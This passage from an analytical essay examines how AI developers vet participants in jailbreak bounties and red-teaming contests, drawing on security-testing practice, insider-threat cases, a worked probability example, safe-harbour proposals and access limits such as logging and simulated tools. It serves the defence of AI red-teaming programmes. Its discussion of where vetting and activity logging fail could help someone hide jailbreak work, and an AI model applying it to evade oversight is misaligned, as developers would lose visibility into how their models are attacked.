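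Developers could learn more about what participants withhold from their own logs. When a participant tests a jailbreak on a bounty account, the logs record the successful answers even if the participant never reports the method. A developer could run its grader over those logs and count the successes that nobody submitted. The count would include people who ran out of time or didn't realise what they had found, and it would miss work that a careful agent finished on another account. Even so, publishing it would give outsiders their first rough idea of how much participants withhold.

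## How well vetting works, and what it costs

A criminal record check won't reveal a tester's family ties, because having them isn't a crime. Every check looks for particular signs, and a hostile person who doesn't show them will pass. AI developers say little about how they check people, so the best descriptions come from ordinary security testing, where for about a decade companies and governments have paid screened strangers to attack their systems.

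### What each check can find

Sanctions screening compares a winner's name with a government list, and it mainly protects whoever is paying. A lawyer quoted in Holland & Knight's *In the Headlines* (2026) warns that sanctions carry strict liability. An employer may be liable for illegal activity that a worker's pay funded, even if it knew nothing about the worker's aims. An organiser that paid a North Korean who used a stolen name could face legal trouble even if he had reported every finding honestly. Screening would probably have missed him, because the stolen name wouldn't be on the list.

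HackerOne requires everybody who submits a report to a paid bounty to pass an identity check using documents, whatever the programme's settings. Anthropic runs its jailbreak bounties there, so its participants have probably shown HackerOne some identification, even though Anthropic's published terms don't mention it. The check connects a finding to a legal name and makes it harder to return after a ban, but good forgeries can defeat it. After KnowBe4 hired a North Korean who had used a stolen identity, its *How a North Korean Fake IT Worker Tried to Infiltrate Us* blamed weaknesses in the company's hiring and background checks.

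For sensitive systems, HackerOne has a stricter tier, Clear, that adds a criminal background check. *Background Checks* says that testers must first pass the identity check, accept tighter confidentiality rules and have earned at least $15,000 in bounties on the platform. That is $5,000 more than Bettridge earned from Gray Swan. An outside company then searches the past seven years of the tester's record, as far as local law allows, and HackerOne repeats the check regularly. The *Clear Rules of Engagement* also allow HackerOne to check court records, sanctions lists and professional references.

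The earnings requirement may deter more infiltrators than the criminal check, because they would have to do a lot of honest work before seeing anything sensitive. A patient government could still have an agent do that work, and the agent would collect the bounties. The criminal check finds only people whom the authorities have already caught, and Security Magazine describes a "huge gap between what occurs and what is reported".

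Synack, a company that supplies screened testers, has more than 1,500. According to its *Building Trust with a Vetted Team of Security Researchers*, applicants go through five steps that assess both skill and trustworthiness, and historically fewer than 10% have got in. Many of the rest may have been rejected for lack of skill, so the figure doesn't show how many were untrustworthy. Synack also bars employees and contractors of bug-bounty companies, according to a job advert. This small loyalty check seems designed to protect Synack from competitors rather than its customers from spies.

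A government security clearance is the most thorough of these checks. American investigators ask about debts, foreign contacts and relatives abroad, so a clearance comes closest to a full loyalty check. Synack uses an existing clearance as a starting point for discussing whether to trust a researcher, and requires one for some federal work. Few AI developers could run such an investigation themselves, and most bounty participants wouldn't accept one for a small chance of winning $25,000.

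| Check | What it can find | Who gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions screening | A name on a government list | Anyone unlisted, or using someone else's name |
| Identity check | A false name, or a banned member returning | A hostile person using their own name, or a very good forgery |
| Criminal background check | Recent convictions | Anyone the authorities haven't caught |
| Track record | Lack of skill, or past misconduct on the platform | A patient infiltrator who does good work |
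| Affiliation questions | Conflicts that the applicant admits | Anyone willing to lie |
| Security clearance | Debts, foreign ties and some lies | People whose loyalty or finances change later |

### Matching the check to the target

The US Defense Department has used lighter checks for public systems than for sensitive ones. Its first bounty, Hack the Pentagon, ran in spring 2016 and covered only public websites. SecurityWeek reported that entrants had to be US persons and could not be on the Treasury's sanctions list. The department ran criminal checks only on people who submitted a valid report. According to Hackett (2016), they could decline the check if they gave up the reward.

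The department screened people after they already knew about a flaw, so the check protected the $150,000 reward fund more than it protected the websites. This was sensible, because anyone could already attack those websites without permission.

The department was stricter in January 2017, when it let outsiders attack an internal system that moves files between sensitive networks. It admitted only 80 researchers, whom Synack had vetted. They spent more than 2,500 hours on the system, or about 31 hours each, and found several extremely critical problems, according to the U.S. Digital Service's *Hack the Pentagon* (2017). In a separate exercise on the Army's recruiting websites, 371 people registered and reported 118 vulnerabilities that the department hadn't known about. The targets were too different to compare the two groups, but the internal exercise shows that 80 screened people can find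 serious flaws.

### A worked example

None of these organisations publishes an error rate for its checks, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 1,000 people apply to a programme, five of them are hostile, and vetting rejects 60% of the hostile applicants and 10% of the honest ones. On average, two hostile and about 896 honest people get through, and the hostile share falls from one in 200 to about one in 450.

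The check also turns away about 100 honest people along with three hostile ones, so roughly 97% of those it rejects meant no harm. The number of applicants an organiser rejects is therefore a poor measure of how many spies it stopped.

If one leaker can do all the damage, the organiser should care about the chance of admitting at least one. If vetting catches each hostile applicant 60% of the time, it has about an 8% chance of catching all five. An organiser that admits everyone who passes therefore has about a 92% chance of admitting at least one of them. If it picks 20 people at random from those who pass, the chance falls to about 4%. The table gives the same calculation for other group sizes, including 183, as in Anthropic's first classifier test.

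| People admitted | Chance of at least one hostile person, without vetting | With vetting |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone eligible | 100% | 92% |
| 183 | 64% | 35% |
| 20 | 10% | 4% |
| 6 | 3% | 1% |

The size of the group affects the risk much more than vetting does. Twenty people chosen without vetting are far safer than the 900 or so who passed it. Vetting would have to catch more than 99% of hostile applicants to get the risk down to 4% while admitting everyone who passes.

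The risk is higher if the organiser doesn't choose at random. Most organisers want the best applicants, and a trained intelligence officer may well be one of them. If a hostile person who passes the vetting is five times as likely to be chosen as an honest one, the risk for a group of 20 rises from about 4% to about 20%.

The example also assumes that each hostile applicant passes or fails independently of the others. If one agency prepared five agents with the same cover story, they might all pass or all fail. The chance of admitting at least one would then be only 40%, but in that case all five would get in.

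### Screened people who betrayed their employers

Three recent cases show how people get past real checks or turn dishonest after passing them. None involved a tester of AI models, but all involved security professionals with access to other people's secrets.

The first case happened at HackerOne itself, where in 2022 an employee who sorted incoming reports resubmitted testers' findings to the same customers under an alias to collect a second bounty. TechTarget's *HackerOne incident raises concerns for insider threats* says the employee contacted seven customers. Duplicate reports are common because two people often find the same flaw, but on 22 June one customer told HackerOne that it doubted the duplicate it had received was a coincidence. The Stack reports that the employee had been able to read the reports since 4 April and lost access on 23 June, about a day after the complaint. HackerOne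 had run background, criminal and reference checks, and admitted that these "did not screen out the threat actor".

The people who read testers' jailbreak reports may also need vetting, because each of them learns how the jailbreak works and could misuse it.

The second case did far more damage. Peter Williams was an executive at Trenchant, a unit of the American defence contractor L3Harris that sells hacking tools to the United States and its close allies. Over three years he stole eight components of these tools and sold them to a Russian broker whose customers include the Russian government. In February 2026 an American court sentenced him to 87 months in prison, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*, which puts Trenchant's loss at $35 million.

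Few candidates would have had better credentials than Williams. He had worked for the Australian Signals Directorate, an intelligence agency that had presumably investigated him thoroughly, though it wouldn't tell The Nightly whether he still held a security clearance. Zero Day's *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything* reports that in 2016 he joined one of the firms that became Trenchant, and that he first wrote to the broker in April 2022. A check when he was hired would therefore have come about six years too early to detect that contact.

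Repeating the check might not have helped either. Williams spent about $1.3 million on cars, holidays, jewellery and a deposit on a house, but his job paid him more than $2.25 million over the same period, so an investigator could have concluded that his salary explained the spending. Prosecutors say he wanted more money and a bigger home, and his family described depression and burnout, but a list of foreign contacts would have shown neither.

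When the FBI warned Trenchant in October 2024 that someone had obtained its tools, the company put Williams in charge of the internal investigation, which ended with one of his subordinates being dismissed. Zero Day says Williams kept stealing during that investigation, and even while he was meeting FBI agents to discuss their own.

The third case involved people hired to respond to ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. Angelo Martino negotiated with attackers for clients of a company called DigitalMint. In 2023 he secretly told a ransomware gang how much five of those clients were willing to pay and how much their insurance covered, in return for a share of the money. The five ransoms totaled about $75 million, according to American Banker's *Ransomware victims got played by their own negotiators*. Martino also attacked other companies himself,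 together with Kevin Martin, a DigitalMint colleague, and Ryan Goldberg, who worked for another incident-response firm.

Courts sentenced Martin and Goldberg to four years each in spring 2026 and Martino to 70 months in July, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Florida Ransomware Negotiator Who Extorted and Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Sentenced*. DigitalMint says it ran background checks. CyberScoop's *Former DigitalMint ransomware negotiator who duped clients sentenced to 70 months* reports that, according to court records, Martino was already committing crimes when the company hired him in 2022. He also had a good CV, having worked in cybersecurity since at least 2015, including for the large contractor Booz Allen Hamilton.

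An initial check could miss Williams because he hadn't yet done anything wrong, and Martino because nobody had caught him. But nobody can calculate a failure rate from these cases, because the people whom screening stops don't make the news and most people who pass never betray anyone. Money was also at least part of the motive in all three cases, so they are weaker evidence about people who are loyal to a government or a cause.

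### What vetting costs

The most direct drawback of vetting is that it rejects some honest people. In the worked example, the check rejects about 100 of them, and the loss depends on who they are. A check that rejected 10% of honest entrants at random would have had a 34% chance of excluding at least one of the four people behind the largest groups of attacks in Gray Swan's prompt injection contest.

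In November 2015 the US Justice Department's inspector general wrote that background checks had stopped some cybersecurity professionals from applying for government jobs, including at the FBI, according to Defense One's *Pentagon Launches First-of-Its-Kind Bug Bounty Program* (2016). Those were permanent jobs, and people may object less to a lighter check for a few weeks' work. But a bounty hunter gives up the same privacy for a much less certain income.

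Pseudonymous experts are harder to accommodate. Some people who break AI models publish only under an online name. They may refuse to give their legal name or sign an NDA without being hostile, because they want to keep the hobby from an employer or publish what they find. Hack the Pentagon's rule suggests a compromise for models already on sale. The developer could accept reports from people who refuse the check but not pay them. This avoids paying strangers, but the developer can't expect many people to work for free.

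Rules about countries exclude people regardless of their character. Local law prevents HackerOne from running its criminal check in 15 countries and territories, including Iran and Syria but also Israel, Hong Kong, Jersey and the Isle of Man. An Israeli researcher with an excellent record therefore can't join the background-checked programmes. Synack bars residents of China and Russia, and its public-sector work is open only to citizens of five English-speaking countries, according to an advert on ClearanceJobs. Such rules are easy to apply, but a spy can live elsewhere or recruit someone with the right passport. They would also have excluded the Chinese teams that used to win Pwn2Own and report what they found.

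Checks also take time. HackerOne says a criminal check takes an average of four to five days in the United States, 11 to 12 in Britain and 12 to 16 in the Netherlands. Anthropic's public challenge lasted a week, so a Dutch applicant who signed up on the first day would have missed it. A developer can avoid this delay by checking people months before it needs them, as HackerOne does, but then it relies on older information.

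Finally, the agreements that come with vetting can keep a finding from others who need it. Members of HackerOne's Clear tier can't publish any report without the customer's written approval, and they can't name the customer. This does little harm when the flaw is in one company's website, but attacks on AI models often work on several developers' products, as they did in Gray Swan's contest. If a tester reports such an attack to one developer under an NDA, the others may stay vulnerable without knowing it.

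### Protecting testers whom nobody has vetted

A developer can also let people test its models without vetting the testers, provided they behave responsibly. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) proposes that AI companies promise not to take legal action against people doing good-faith research in the public interest, as long as they follow established practice for disclosing security flaws. It calls this a legal safe harbour. It also proposes a technical safe harbour, in which companies promise not to close researchers' accounts for the same work.

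The paper's most important condition is that AI companies should not be the ones to decide what counts as good faith. At the time, Meta and Anthropic reserved that decision to their own "sole discretion", so a researcher who embarrassed either company had to rely on its goodwill.

This proposal bases protection on what people do, so it can cover the pseudonymous expert and the Israeli researcher. Its weakness is that a developer often can't distinguish a researcher from an attacker during testing, because both send the same forbidden requests. A hostile person could claim protection, collect several jailbreaks and report only the least serious. They would gain no extra access, though, only more time before the developer closes the account. That seems acceptable for most subjects, but for biological weapons a developer would have good reason to stop the conversation before asking about motives.

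Protection is also of limited use to people who don't know where to send their findings. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to didn't know about existing channels, particularly OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Only three of the 12 systems let people report anonymously, although nine allowed some form of public disclosure. The reporting forms had between seven and 53 fields.

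Anthropic's form on HackerOne is one of the three that accept anonymous reports. This seems to conflict with HackerOne's rule that everyone who reports to a paid bounty must prove their identity. People can probably report anonymously but can't collect a bounty if they do.

Testers can also break the law by accident. In many countries it is illegal to possess sexual images of children whatever the reason, so someone who tests whether an image generator will produce them and keeps the result as evidence may commit a crime. Only one of the 12 systems had any guidance on this. A promise from the developer not to sue wouldn't protect the tester from prosecution.

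Longpre and colleagues built their own reporting system, also called FLARE-AI. It has six required fields, accepts anonymous reports and can send one report to several developers and public databases at once. Users can also download a report to handle themselves, without the system storing or sending it.

Sending one report to many recipients addresses attacks that work on several products. But it also exposes the report to more people, and the HackerOne employee was the kind of person who reads such reports. For a prompt injection that every developer can fix within days, wide circulation is probably worth the risk. For a universal jailbreak in biology, the tester would do better to contact a short list of affected developers and leave out the public databases.

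### Limiting access instead of people

Checks on people fail when someone lies well or turns hostile after being admitted, perhaps years later. Limits on access still help in these cases because they apply to every participant. Halving the harm that each participant could do reduces expected damage as much as a check that catches half the hostile applicants, without rejecting anyone. But limits on access usually make the test less like a real attack.

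| Limit | What it protects | What realism it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding models' names | Commercial secrets about unreleased models | Real attackers know which model they are attacking and can study it |
| Simulated tools | Real records, money and customers | Faults in the real installation don't show up |
| Harmless stand-in questions | The public, from dangerous answers | Filters may treat mild questions differently from dangerous ones |
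| Staged access | Unguarded models and unreleased filters | Newcomers can't find problems that only deeper access reveals |
| Logging all activity | The organiser, by tying findings to accounts | Real attackers can use their own equipment and try to stay hidden |
| Fast fixes | Customers, after a finding leaks | Little, but a changing target is harder to measure |

Simulated tools offer the best trade-off in contests about agents, but they are least useful for finding weaknesses in how the parts of a system interact. For example, a simulation containing only the model and the filter would not have revealed the software fault found in Anthropic's first classifier test.

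Stand-in questions keep a tester from getting dangerous answers, but the tester still learns the attack method, so these questions are much more useful when the developer can block the method quickly. The developer can also have a few trusted people try the winning methods on the real questions, so that the crowd never sees those questions. This takes some time, and the developer still has to trust somebody.

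Synack describes its logging in the most detail. All its testers' traffic goes through a private connection that records everything they send, and the company can pause or stop a test at the push of a button. The logs give an organiser a good chance of working out who knew about a leaked finding, but they don't cover anything a tester does on a personal account.

The person who reads the logs must also be honest. HackerOne's logs helped its security team identify the dishonest employee soon after a customer complained. Trenchant kept its tools on a network with no internet connection, but Williams carried them out on a portable device. He also had "super user" access, which let him see all the activity and logs on that network. An organiser should therefore choose someone without access to the secrets to read the logs, and should never let the person with the widest access investigate a leak.

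Staged access helps with the timing problem in the Williams case if the organiser also takes access away. HackerOne requires Clear members to stay active and keep up the quality of their reports, or they may lose their place. That rule is mainly about competence, but it also reduces the number of dormant accounts. An AI developer could end all access when each round closes and make people apply again for the next model. It would lose some experienced testers who didn't bother to reapply, but it would have fewer people to worry about and could ask applicants again who employs them.
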